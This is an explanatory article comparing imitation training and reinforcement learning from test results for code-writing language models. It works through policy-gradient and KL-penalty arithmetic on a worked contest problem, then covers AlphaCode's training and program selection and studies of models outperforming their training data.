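# Training code-writing models on test results instead of human solutions

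## Two ways to train a model to write programs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. Programs are text, so the model can write them too, and developers have two main ways to make it better at this. In imitation, they train the model to give a high probability to programs that people wrote. Researchers also call this supervised fine-tuning when it follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of general text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own programs, a checker runs them against tests, and the developers adjust the model to make passing programs more likely.

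Much of the evidence on how the two methods compare comes from competitive programming, in which people solve algorithmic problems within a time limit. Between 2022 and 2026, AI systems rose from the middle of the field in these contests to the top. All of them started from models trained on large amounts of human code. A system might do better than the code it learned from because of the training signal, the data, or a search through many candidate programs when it answers.

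### Contests and their scoring

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual form of a programming contest. Competitors get five to ten written problems and about three hours. They send their programs to a server, which runs each one on an exhaustive set of hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all. Each problem statement includes a few example inputs with the correct outputs, called public tests, but a program can pass these and still fail the hidden tests.

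One of the problems they reproduce is Backspace, which is of medium difficulty. The input contains two strings of letters, s and t. A typist types s letter by letter, but may press Backspace instead of typing any letter, to delete the last letter still on the screen. The program must print YES if the typist can end up with t, and NO otherwise. For example, "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb". The program has 2 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory, and the strings in one input can total 200,000 letters.

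A slow program for this problem tries every pattern of letters and Backspaces. It passes the public tests at once, because their longest typed string has six letters and therefore only 64 patterns. But the problem allows strings of 100,000 letters, for which the number of patterns has about 30,000 digits, and the program exceeds the time limit. A buggy program checks only whether the letters of t occur in s in the right order. It is fast, but it fails a public test because it prints YES for "ababa" and "bb", where the correct answer is NO. A correct program compares the two strings starting from their last letters. When the letters match, it moves back one letter in each string. When they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace, which also removes the letter before, so the program moves back two letters in s.

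Backspace comes from Codeforces, a platform that holds weekly contests and had more than 500,000 active users when Li and colleagues wrote. AtCoder, a Japanese platform, runs similar contests, as well as "heuristic" ones where a perfect answer is out of reach and programs compete for the best score. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three who share one computer. It ranks teams by problems solved, then by time. Universal Cup's *Rules* for its 2026 finals, which follow the ICPC format, add 20 minutes to a team's time for each rejected submission on a problem it later solves.

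The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, gives partial credit. Under its 2025 rules, contestants have five hours on each of two days to solve three tasks worth 100 points each, for a maximum of 600. Each task is divided into subtasks. A program's score on a subtask is its score on the worst test case in that subtask, and the contestant keeps the best score for each subtask across at most 50 submissions. For example, if a contestant's first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and the second earns 0 and 40, the contestant finishes with 70. Contestants learn how a program failed, such as by a wrong output or a timeout, but under the IOI's *contest rules* for 2026 they can't see the test cases or the program's own output. According to the IOI's description of its 2026 grading system, the public examples form a separate subtask worth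 zero points.

Codeforces also rates its contestants, on a scale that Li and colleagues liken to the Elo system of chess. An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* sets out. Problems have ratings too. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark that compares language models with human contestants, explains the connection: someone whose rating equals that of the problem has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. For other ratings the Elo formula gives

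P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((problem rating − contestant rating) / 400)).

Backspace has a rating of 1500, so a contestant rated 1900 would solve it about 91% of the time and one rated 1100 about 9%. Researchers can use the same formula in reverse to estimate a model's rating from the problems it solves. Unlike a pass rate, this estimate accounts for the difficulty of the problems. *CodeElo* (2025) does this by submitting the model's programs to Codeforces, which runs them on the same hidden tests as everyone else's.

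This setting appeals to people who train models because the problem-setters have already specified the task exactly and written the tests, and a verdict takes only a few seconds of computing. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) contrasts this kind of judge, which is a program, with the judge in preference tuning, which is a model that had to learn what people like. However, the IOI warns that a program's score can change on re-evaluation if it runs very close to the limits. A wrong program can also pass because the tests are finite, and the IOI treats reverse-engineering the test data and tailoring a program to it as cheating.

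### What the two objectives reward

Write x for the problem statement, y for a program made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model writes y when given x. The model picks each token in the light of those before it, so π(y | x) is a product with one factor per token. Imitation maximises the average, over pairs of a problem and a human solution, of

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

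Pretraining has the same objective, only with general text in place of chosen solutions.

In RL the program comes from the model, and the quantity to maximise is the average verdict:

J = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π(· | x),

where r is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 if it does not. With a reward of this kind, as *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) notes, J is simply the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

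Neural networks learn by following gradients, and here J presents a difficulty. A verdict jumps from 0 to 1, so nobody can compute how it would respond to a slight change in a program. The policy gradient avoids the problem ("policy" is the RL term for the model as a chooser of actions). Written out, J is the sum over all programs of π(y | x) times r(x, y). Only π depends on the model's parameters, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. Therefore

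∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

The formula amounts to sampling programs from the model, running them, finding for each one the change in parameters that would make it more likely, multiplying that change by the program's reward, and averaging the results. None of these steps requires a derivative of the checker. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) gives the formula in this form under its old name, REINFORCE, and treats the whole response as one action.

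A failed program has no effect on training so far, because its reward is zero. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline b, such as the model's average reward on the problem, and use the advantage, r − b, in place of the reward. The expected gradient stays the same because the probabilities must still sum to one, but estimates from a few samples become less noisy, and failed programs now become less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, takes the baseline from a group of attempts at the same problem and also divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the resulting weights for a 0/1 reward. If the model succeeds with probability p, a success gets the weight √((1−p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). At p = 5%, these are about 4.4 and −0.23, so each success has much more influence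 than each failure.

The two methods update the model in similar ways. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write both updates as an average of ∇ log π multiplied by a "gradient coefficient". This coefficient is 1 for every token of every human solution in imitation, and is the reward in plain RL. The methods also differ in who writes the programs, which is humans in imitation and the model itself in RL. In a method halfway between the two, developers sample many answers from a model, keep the correct ones and train on those by imitation. The coefficient is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, and the answers are checked before training begins.

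*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) takes the likeness further by treating imitation as a form of RL whose reward is 1 only when the output matches the expert's text exactly, with an extra weight of one over the model's probability of that output. Under this view, a correct program with different variable names gets no reward. The paper offers this as a theoretical lens, and it should be used only as one, because training a network on one text also shifts the probability of similar texts. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticizes imitation for giving the same coefficient to a solution the model has mastered as to one it cannot yet produce. The update still tends to be smaller for the mastered solution, because ∇ log π shrinks as the probability of a solution approaches one.

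The more serious weakness of imitation for programming is that training gives every token equal weight, so a token in a comment counts as much as one in a loop bound. Li and colleagues point out that changing one character can completely change what a program does, and they found that the imitation loss on unseen solutions was a poor proxy for the share of problems solved.

RL, by contrast, uses only the test verdict. A nearly correct program that fails gets the same score as nonsense, a wrong program that passes gets the same score as a correct one, and readability doesn't affect the score. A program of several hundred lines yields a single bit of feedback, which the simple version above applies equally to every token, useful or not.

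The two methods also need different data. Imitation needs solutions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists the cost of good human-written answers and the use of a fixed dataset among imitation's main limits. However, contest archives make solutions more plentiful in programming than in most fields. RL needs questions paired with verifiers (*ReSyn*, 2026), and the model supplies the attempts. The attempts change as the model does, so the training data keep pace with it, but some of the attempts have to succeed.

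### An example with three programs

Suppose that 70% of the human answers to Backspace are the slow program, 25% are the buggy one and 5% are the correct one, and that a model has learned to produce the programs in these proportions. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each program as a single choice. The model has one number for each program, called its logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three.

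Further imitation training doesn't change the model, because its probability for each program already equals that program's share of the data. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the derivative of the log-probability of a training program i as 1 − pᵢ for its own logit and −pⱼ for the logit of any other program j. Averaged over the collection, the gradient for each logit is the program's share of the data minus its probability under the model. This difference is zero here, so the pass rate stays at 5%.

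The gradient of the expected reward with respect to each program's logit is p(r − J), the program's probability times its advantage. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves the general form. With J = 0.05, the gradient is 0.70 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.035 for the slow program, 0.25 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.0125 for the buggy one, and 0.05 × (1 − 0.05) = +0.0475 for the correct one. These sum to zero, so the step moves probability between programs. A step of size 10 adds ten times these values to the logits and raises the pass rate from 5% to about 10%.

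| Program | Verdict | At the start | Gradient | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Time limit exceeded | 70% | −0.035 | 62% | 42% | 4% |
| Buggy | Wrong answer | 25% | −0.0125 | 28% | 26% | 4% |
| Correct | Accepted | 5% | +0.0475 | 10% | 32% | 92% |

In the table, the buggy program becomes more likely after the first step even though its logit falls, because the slow program's logit falls further. Progress also speeds up, because the gradient for the correct program is p(1 − p), which is small when success is rare and largest at p = 50%.

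Real training estimates the gradient from samples because the exact gradient isn't available. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem, each with a 5% chance of success, all eight fail about 66% of the time. Every reward then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. With 64 attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 4%.

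If the correct program has a probability of exactly zero, J is also zero, and so are all three gradients: 0.70 × (0 − 0), 0.25 × (0 − 0) and 0 × (1 − 0). The model therefore never changes. Mroueh's proof that GRPO raises the success rate therefore assumes that the starting model's rate is above zero. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but a program with a probability of one in a million takes about a million attempts to appear once, which in practice often has the same effect. The 2025 study DELTA examines problems where no attempt succeeds.

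Imitation can teach the model a correct program that it would never write itself. If that program makes up 5% of the data and has probability zero under the model, its gradient is +0.05, and the model starts to learn it. This is the strongest reason to train on human solutions, as DeepMind did with AlphaCode (Li et al.). The example also understates how well imitation can work, because the failed programs in the data hold the pass rate at 5%. Running the checker over the data first and keeping only the programs that pass changes the gradients to −0.70, −0.25 and +0.95. Imitation then drives the pass rate towards 100%, much faster than RL did.

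### The pull of the base model

Left alone, RL can carry a model a long way from its starting point and damage abilities that the reward does not measure. Many developers therefore add a penalty for leaving the base model, the model as it stood before RL. The objective becomes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ base).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π/base) over programs drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every program. The coefficient β controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

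This objective has an exact solution, which *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) calls well known. The best distribution gives each program

base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

divided by the sum of this quantity over all programs. Take β = 0.5 in the example. The correct program's weight is 0.05 × e² ≈ 0.369, and the other two keep their weights of 0.70 and 0.25. Dividing by the total of 1.319 gives 28% for the correct program, 53% for the slow one and 19% for the buggy one.

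The best possible model still fails 72% of the time because of the penalty. A model that always wrote the correct program would earn a reward of 1, but its divergence from the base model would be log(1/0.05), about 3.0, and the penalty is half of that. Its score would be −0.5, compared with 0.05 for the unchanged base model and 0.14 for the model that passes 28% of the time. A smaller β allows a higher pass rate. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the relation between β and the final pass rate. By that relation, reaching a 90% pass rate in this example requires β ≈ 0.19, whereas a base model that already passed half the time would reach it with β = 0.45. Because the same β has different effects on different models, Dymetman suggests specifying the target pass rate instead.

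The optimal model gives every passing program the same multiplier, e^(1/β), and gives failing programs no multiplier. If the base model writes one correct program three times as often as another, the optimal model does too. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal model approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with failing programs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. A program with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever β is, so in this sense RL with a penalty reweights programs that the base model could already write.

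The formula gives the best distribution for one problem taken alone, but a real network uses the same parameters for all problems. Practice on easy problems may therefore raise the chances of a program that the base model almost never wrote, and only experiments can show whether it does. Some developers also drop the penalty that the formula assumes. Even with the penalty, training may never find the optimum. With β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, enough in principle to raise a program's probability from one in a million to above 99%, but the model has to sample the program before the checker can reward it.

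Training can also leave a model with less variety than the filtered model. The expected reward alone is the same whether a model always writes one correct program or writes a hundred different correct ones. Dymetman illustrates the possible loss of variety with a very small experiment, in which the "programs" are strings of three symbols from an alphabet of three. The verifier accepts a string if its first and last symbols match, which is true of 9 of the 27 strings. The model can see only the previous symbol when it picks the next one, so it cannot represent the filtered model. At β = 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on a single string. Six of the nine valid strings, which hold about 49% of the filtered model's probability, were left with almost none. Dymetman presents the extension of this result to real language models only as a qualitative prediction.

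### Counting attempts

A model scores higher when it gets more attempts at each problem, so a score means little without the number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the 5% model, this is 5% at k = 1, 40% at k = 10 and 99.4% at k = 100. RL on the plain verdict optimizes pass@1. The gap between pass@1 and pass@100 shows how much a model's success depends on which programs happen to be sampled.

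Contests limit submissions, so Li and colleagues use a measure called n@k. The system samples k programs and submits at most n of them, and it solves the problem if any submission passes. It may choose which programs to submit using only information a competitor would have, which includes the public tests but not the hidden ones. Their usual setting is 10@k. When n equals k, n@k is the same as pass@k, so pass@k is the upper bound for any method of selecting from k samples.

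Suppose the 5% model writes 100 programs and may submit ten. In practice, each of the three kinds of program can be written in many ways, so the system cannot submit one of each. If it picks at random, it solves the problem 40% of the time, no better than pass@10. If it first runs the public tests, the buggy programs are removed, one in fifteen of the remaining programs is correct, and ten picks succeed about 50% of the time. A perfect selector would reach 99.4%. The model's parameters are the same in every case. Training and selection at answer time can both raise a contest score, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which one did.

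### Four meanings of outperforming the data

Claims that a system has "outperformed the human data" usually have one of four things in mind.

The most modest claim is that the model beats the average author. Li and colleagues report that AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3% in ten simulated Codeforces contests, close to the middle of the field. Its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months, so whether it beats the average depends on which programmers are counted. Beating the average author also doesn't require RL. People make different mistakes, and a system that imitates all of them and then discards the programs that fail the public tests can do better than the typical person it copied, as the 5% model did with its ten submissions.

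Beating the best author is harder, and a system must do this to take first place in a contest. It can do so without any new ideas. If three authors have each mastered one technique, say graphs, geometry and strings, and a contest has one problem of each type, each author solves one problem, while a model that has learned from all three solves them all and wins. A human contestant also has only a few hours and works on one attempt at a time, whereas a system may run thousands in parallel, so a win should be credited to the whole system and its computing budget.

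A third claim is that the system wrote a program that no person had written. Taken literally, this is easy to achieve, since changing the variable names produces a new text. Li and colleagues checked AlphaCode for copying and found that it does not solve problems by duplicating sections of its training code. But a newly written program can still carry out a textbook algorithm. Better evidence would be a program that is measurably faster or shorter than every known program for the same task.

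The last claim is that, after training, the system solves problems that its own base model could not solve in many tries. This claim needs to specify the number of tries, k, because a program with a probability of one in 10,000 turns up in 100 attempts about 1% of the time and in 100,000 attempts almost always. The claim involves no comparison with people, and it can be true or false independently of the others. A model whose pass rate rises from 5% to 95% on every problem in a contest might beat every human there without solving anything that its base model would not have solved in a hundred tries. A small model that learns to sort a list for the first time has gone beyond its base model, but not beyond any human author.

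## AlphaCode (2022): human solutions for training, tests for choosing what to submit

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, introduced AlphaCode in February 2022. AlphaCode learned from programs that people had written. It used tests mainly when answering a problem, running its candidate programs on them to choose which ones to submit. It performed about as well as the median contestant in programming contests without being trained with any reward for passing tests, which makes it a useful baseline for later RL systems.

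### From GitHub to ten submissions

Li and colleagues first trained models of several sizes, from 300 million to 41 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. This stage, called pretraining, used 715 GB of code in about 86 million files and twelve languages, and 41% of it was C++. Given 100,000 samples and ten submissions per problem, a one-billion-parameter model solved 21.5% of the validation problems with pretraining and 10.5% without it. A model that had only been pretrained solved none of the validation problems with 13,000 samples per problem.

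For the second stage, Li and colleagues built CodeContests, a dataset of contest problems and human submissions, mostly from Codeforces. It has 13,328 problems for training, 117 for validation (which they used to tune the system) and 165 for testing. The average training problem has about 920 submissions in C++, Python and Java, and about 36% of them are correct. All the training data were online by July 14, 2021, and the validation and test problems appeared later, so the model could not have seen their solutions. They also generated extra tests, which cut the rate of false positives from 62% to 4%.

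For a new problem, AlphaCode writes up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. It puts a random difficulty rating and random topic tags at the top of each prompt to make the programs more varied. The tags change what the model writes. One validation problem gives a prime number P and asks for two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide P. A short answer is 2 and P − 1, which both leave 1. In a run of about 2,000 samples, the tag "number theory" produced 29 correct programs and "brute force" produced 9.

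The system then runs all the samples on the public tests and discards those that fail, about 99%. This leaves no candidates for about one problem in ten, but thousands for others, many of which do the same thing with different code. Submitting several of these would waste attempts, so the system groups the remaining programs by behaviour. A separate model, which Li and colleagues trained to write test inputs, supplies 50 new inputs. The system runs up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on them and puts programs with the same outputs into one cluster. The correct outputs are unknown, and some inputs may break the rules of the problem, but they can still separate programs that behave differently.

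AlphaCode submits one program from the largest cluster, then one from the second largest, and so on, up to ten programs. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because programs can be wrong in many ways while correct programs tend to agree. The method can miss differences in speed. In the Backspace example, the slow program and the correct one give the same outputs on short inputs, so they would share a cluster unless one of the new inputs was long enough to make the slow program time out. OpenAI later used a similar selection procedure for its contest system o1-ioi.

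### Two departures from plain imitation

Nearly two thirds of the submissions in CodeContests are wrong, and a model trained only to imitate them would copy the wrong ones too. Li and colleagues therefore added a line to each training problem that labeled the submission as correct or incorrect. When AlphaCode answers a new problem, this line always reads "CORRECT SOLUTION", so the model can learn from the wrong submissions without producing more of them. They also trained the model to predict whether a submission was correct, but did not use these predictions to choose programs. AlphaCode's training therefore used test results, but only for programs that people wrote.

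The other departure was the training objective, GOLD, which comes from *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020). Pang and He developed it for tasks such as summarization and translation, which have many good answers. Imitation heavily penalizes a model that gives any human answer a very low probability, so the model has to spread its probability over all of them, which Pang and He call high recall. Users care more about precision, meaning that what the model writes is good. The same applies in a programming contest, where one correct program is enough.

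To derive GOLD, Pang and He start from the policy gradient but average over human texts instead of the model's own. To correct for the change of author, they multiply each term by the text's probability under the model divided by its probability under the human author, a standard technique called importance weighting. The exact weight is a product over all the tokens so far, which made training sensitive to its settings, so they use only the ratio for the current token. They don't know the human probabilities and treat them as constant. In the simplest version of GOLD, every human text has a reward of 1. The update for a token with probability P under the model is then

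P ∇ log P,

compared with ∇ log P in imitation. Since P ∇ log P equals ∇P, GOLD raises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas imitation raises the sum of their logarithms.

Li and colleagues used a milder version for AlphaCode. They replaced the weight P with its square root, or with 0.05 if the square root was smaller. The table gives the size of the push on the logit of a token in a human program, calculated as the weight times 1 − P. It leaves out the effect of tempering, which divides the logits by a constant during training to reduce overfitting.

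| Model's probability for the human token | Imitation | GOLD with weight P | AlphaCode's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

Imitation training makes the largest updates on the tokens that are least likely under the model. GOLD gives these tokens little weight and trains mostly on tokens that are already fairly likely, so the model concentrates on kinds of solution that it can nearly write. AlphaCode sets a minimum weight of 0.05 so that unlikely tokens still affect training.

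Pang and He describe GOLD as offline reinforcement learning, but the reward is the same for every human program in the data, and the update contains no programs written by the model. AlphaCode was never rewarded during training for writing a program that passed a checker's tests. Pang and He had good reason to avoid exploration, because a model might find a good summary unlike the human one and nobody had a reliable way to recognize it. A checker can reliably recognize a good program, so their argument does not apply to contests. However, fewer than 1% of AlphaCode's samples passed even the public tests, so rewards for passing all the tests would have been rare.

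### Results in contests

Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests in December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. Its average rank was in the top 54.3%, including an estimated penalty for the time the system would have needed. It would have ranked in the top 48.4% with no time penalty and the top 77.2% with the maximum penalty. AlphaCode made an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. In two further runs without the limit of ten submissions per problem, its average rank rose to the top 48.8%, but it used nearly 29 submissions per solved problem. The hardest problem it solved had a rating of 1800, compared with the system's estimated rating of 1238. *Science* later published the work (DeepMind, 2022).

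On CodeContests, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% of the validation problems with a million samples and ten submissions per problem. With 100,000 samples per problem, it solved 31.8% of the validation problems and 29.6% of the test problems. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the two sets and to some overfitting.

To see what produced these scores, they added the parts of the system one at a time to a one-billion-parameter model. All rows below include the filter on public tests and allow ten submissions.

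| Part added | 1,000 samples | 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Extra training in filling gaps in the problem text | 6.6% | 20.7% |
| Tempering | 7.7% | 21.9% |
| Tags and ratings | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Correctness labels and predictions | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| GOLD | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| Clustering | 12.2% | 28.4% |

The labels and GOLD together almost double the solve rate at 1,000 samples, from 6.8% to 12.4%. At a million samples they add less than two points, and the uncertainty ranges for the individual steps overlap. Better training makes each sample more likely to be correct, which matters less when there are a million of them. Clustering helps more when there are more samples, because there is little to sort when only a few programs survive the filter. The number of samples makes the largest difference. The model with GOLD goes from 12.4% at 1,000 samples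 to 24.2% at a million. More samples help only because of the filter. When Li and colleagues picked ten programs at random instead, the solve rate stayed flat however many samples the model wrote.

In December 2023 the laboratory, by then called Google DeepMind, presented a successor, AlphaCode 2. According to the *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the laboratory trained Gemini Pro, a general language model, with GOLD on about 15,000 problems and 30 million human code samples, then briefly on a different, higher-quality dataset. Like AlphaCode, AlphaCode 2 writes up to a million programs, filters and clusters them, and submits at most ten. For selection, it adds a second Gemini Pro model that estimates how likely a program is to be correct and picks the best one from each of the ten largest clusters.

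On 77 problems from 12 contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43%, against 25% for AlphaCode, and Google DeepMind estimated that it did better than 85% of the participants. AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode's results with a million. Google DeepMind credits Gemini for much of the improvement but does not separately measure the contributions of the language model, the data and the new scoring model. The filter removed about 95% of AlphaCode 2's samples, compared with 99% of AlphaCode's, which suggests that the programs had become better, although the two figures come from different problems. Google DeepMind (2025) later reported gold-medal-level results for Gemini at the ICPC.

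### Why the loss can rise while the model improves

In an early training run of the one-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that the share of validation problems it solved, with 1,024 samples and ten submissions, kept improving well after the imitation loss on the validation solutions began to rise. That loss began rising after about 50,000 steps, while the loss on the training solutions kept falling. Engineers usually take this as a sign of overfitting and stop training.

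They hypothesize that the model was moving probability from unusual solutions to typical ones. Suppose half the people who solve a problem use a common solution and half use an unusual one. A model gives each solution a probability of 1% and otherwise writes wrong programs. Its average loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and 2% of its programs are correct. After more training, the common solution has a probability of 3% and the unusual one 0.01%. The loss has risen to about 6.4, because the logarithm heavily penalizes the unusual solution's low probability. But 3% of the programs are now correct, and the chance of at least one success in ten samples has risen from 18% to 26%.

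Pang and He saw the same divergence in ordinary text. On the task of writing questions about a passage, the simplest version of GOLD raised the perplexity on unseen human questions from 29 to 111. (Perplexity is e to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is normally better.) Yet the model's questions matched the human ones slightly better, scoring 15.0 instead of 14.2 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences. BLEU is a weak measure of quality, but other versions of GOLD gained more on it, and human raters preferred the output of one of them to the imitation model's.

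The loss would matter less if training could fully minimize it, because the model would then reproduce the mix of human solutions exactly. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines when a learner can get near that point. Maximizing likelihood works well if the programmers' habits follow one of a small number of patterns, but the habits of thousands of programmers with their own styles do not. It is more plausible that the rule for what counts as correct is simple. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximizing likelihood can fail under this weaker assumption, even in simple cases. They also give a different learning method that succeeds with the same kind of examples, however many correct answers each question has. The failures in these cases therefore come from the objective, since the human solutions contain enough information.

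Sometimes a program can learn from a checker's verdicts what it could not learn from any number of correct examples. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares these two ways of learning, and one of its constructions can be retold with three programs, A, B and C, for every problem. Either A is always correct, along with B on some problems and C on the others in an arbitrary pattern, or A is always wrong and both B and C are always correct. A learner with a checker submits A once, then always writes A if it passed and B if it failed. If the learner instead sees only human solutions, and people never happen to write A, every solution it sees is a B or a C, which fits both possibilities. However many it sees, it cannot tell whether A is safe or, if the first possibility holds, which of B and C is correct on a new problem.

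Even where examples are enough, a learner may need many more examples than verdicts. If a problem has at most ℓ correct answers and the learner may fail on a share ε of problems, the number of examples needed can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, while the number of verdicts needed for the same tasks grows roughly as 1/ε. With ℓ = 3, halving the failure rate can take eight times as many examples but only about twice as many verdicts. But these are worst cases, and Hanneke and colleagues' general bound for verdicts also grows with the number of possible answers, because a learner that guesses blindly will rarely hit a correct one. The number of possible programs is enormous, so only a model that can already write plausible programs can benefit from this advantage of verdicts.

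### Copying from the training data

A system trained on millions of human submissions might do well just by finding an old program that solves the new problem. Li and colleagues tested this by running one solution from each training problem on the validation problems, and none solved any of them. When they split the problems at random instead of by date, the same procedure solved 4.1%, so splitting by date removes some easy successes.

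They also checked for shorter copied passages by measuring the longest stretch of text that each of 50 C++ and 50 Python solutions by the model shared with the training data. Human solutions to the same problems shared stretches of similar length. Less than 1% of the model's solutions shared more than 600 consecutive characters with a program in CodeContests, compared with about 3% of the human ones. Most of the shared text was routine code for reading input. They read 50 solutions more closely and found none in which the model had copied the central logic.

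In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) independently compared 44 correct AlphaCode programs with 31,736 human programs for the same 22 problems. They split each program into runs of three consecutive tokens and measured the similarity of two programs as the number of runs they shared, as a fraction of all the runs in either. The similarity between an AlphaCode program and the closest human one averaged 0.56 in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Four AlphaCode programs were identical to a human one, all on problems with the lowest difficulty rating, 800. On average, only 3% of the runs in AlphaCode's C++ programs and 9% in its Python programs appeared in none of the human programs.

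Lertbanjongngam and colleagues conclude that AlphaCode writes a mixture of many people's code. The figures only weakly support this, because three tokens is a very short run. A person writing from scratch would also share most three-token runs with hundreds of other programs. The four exact matches cannot be copies of those human programs, since the contests took place after AlphaCode's training data ended. The easiest problems have few sensible short solutions, so programs can match without copying. The speed comparison is more informative, and it shows no improvement on the human programs. On large inputs, the most similar human program was significantly faster for 11 of the 22 C++ programs, and eight of AlphaCode's ran for more than five seconds.

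### Whether imitation stops at its authors' level

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained only to imitate people can outperform them, using chess because ratings make comparison easy. The researchers trained small language models on the move records of human games from the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned only to predict the next character in the record, with no rules, no view of the board and no reward for winning. Zhang and colleagues then rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three different levels.

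The outcome depended on the temperature, a number that the system divides the logits by before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the probabilities it learned, and near zero it almost always takes the most likely option. With a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

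Zhang and colleagues explain this as majority voting. Suppose that in some position each player picks the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that imitates the players perfectly at temperature 1 also picks the best move 40% of the time. They prove in general that such a model cannot beat the best of its sources if every source is equally likely to supply the answer in every position, because its expected score is then the average of theirs. Near temperature zero, however, the model plays the best move every time, because 40% is more than 10%. But if the players all make the same mistake the other 60% of the time, the model makes that mistake every time and does worse than any of them.

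Low temperature therefore helps only if the sources make different mistakes and the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a lack of variety held back the third model, and they found that players' choices in common positions were less varied in the data with the higher cap. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only three models and the measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game. They also found that, for the model trained on players up to 1000, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders.

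In programming, the condition often fails. In the Backspace example, 70% of programmers wrote the slow program, so a model at low temperature would write it every time. Voting on a program's text also works poorly, because correct solutions differ in wording and a single wrong text can be more common than any one correct text. AlphaCode instead samples from a distribution slightly flatter than the one it learned, so that rare solutions appear, and then uses the public tests to remove wrong programs, however common they are. It then clusters the remaining programs by behaviour, which amounts to a vote on what they do instead of their text. At a million samples, this vote raised the solve rate of the one-billion-parameter model from 24.2% to 28.4%.

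*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two ways besides voting for a model to outdo its sources, and tests all three with simulated experts who write about invented facts. In the voting test, a model trained on 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, with independent errors, got more than 80% right at low temperature. A model can also benefit when experts have different specialities, as long as they write more about what they know than about what they don't. CodeContests does not depend on programmers submitting mostly what they get right, because its labels mark the wrong submissions.

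The third way is to combine knowledge from different people to answer a question that none of them could. Abreu and colleagues argue that this works only if the facts share a structure that is simpler for the model to learn than a long list of separate answers. A new contest problem is closer to this case than the chess experiment is, because no program in the training data solves it. AlphaCode solved a third of the validation problems, so it must have adapted or combined what it had learned.

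Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. AlphaCode was too far below the best programmers whose solutions it was trained on to test this. It solved no problem rated above 1800 in its ten contests, while CodeContests includes problems rated up to 3500. AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the field, but its successor reached the 85th percentile with the same training objective, so imitation can produce better results than AlphaCode's.

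## From CodeRL to RLEF (2022 to 2025): rewarding a model for passing tests

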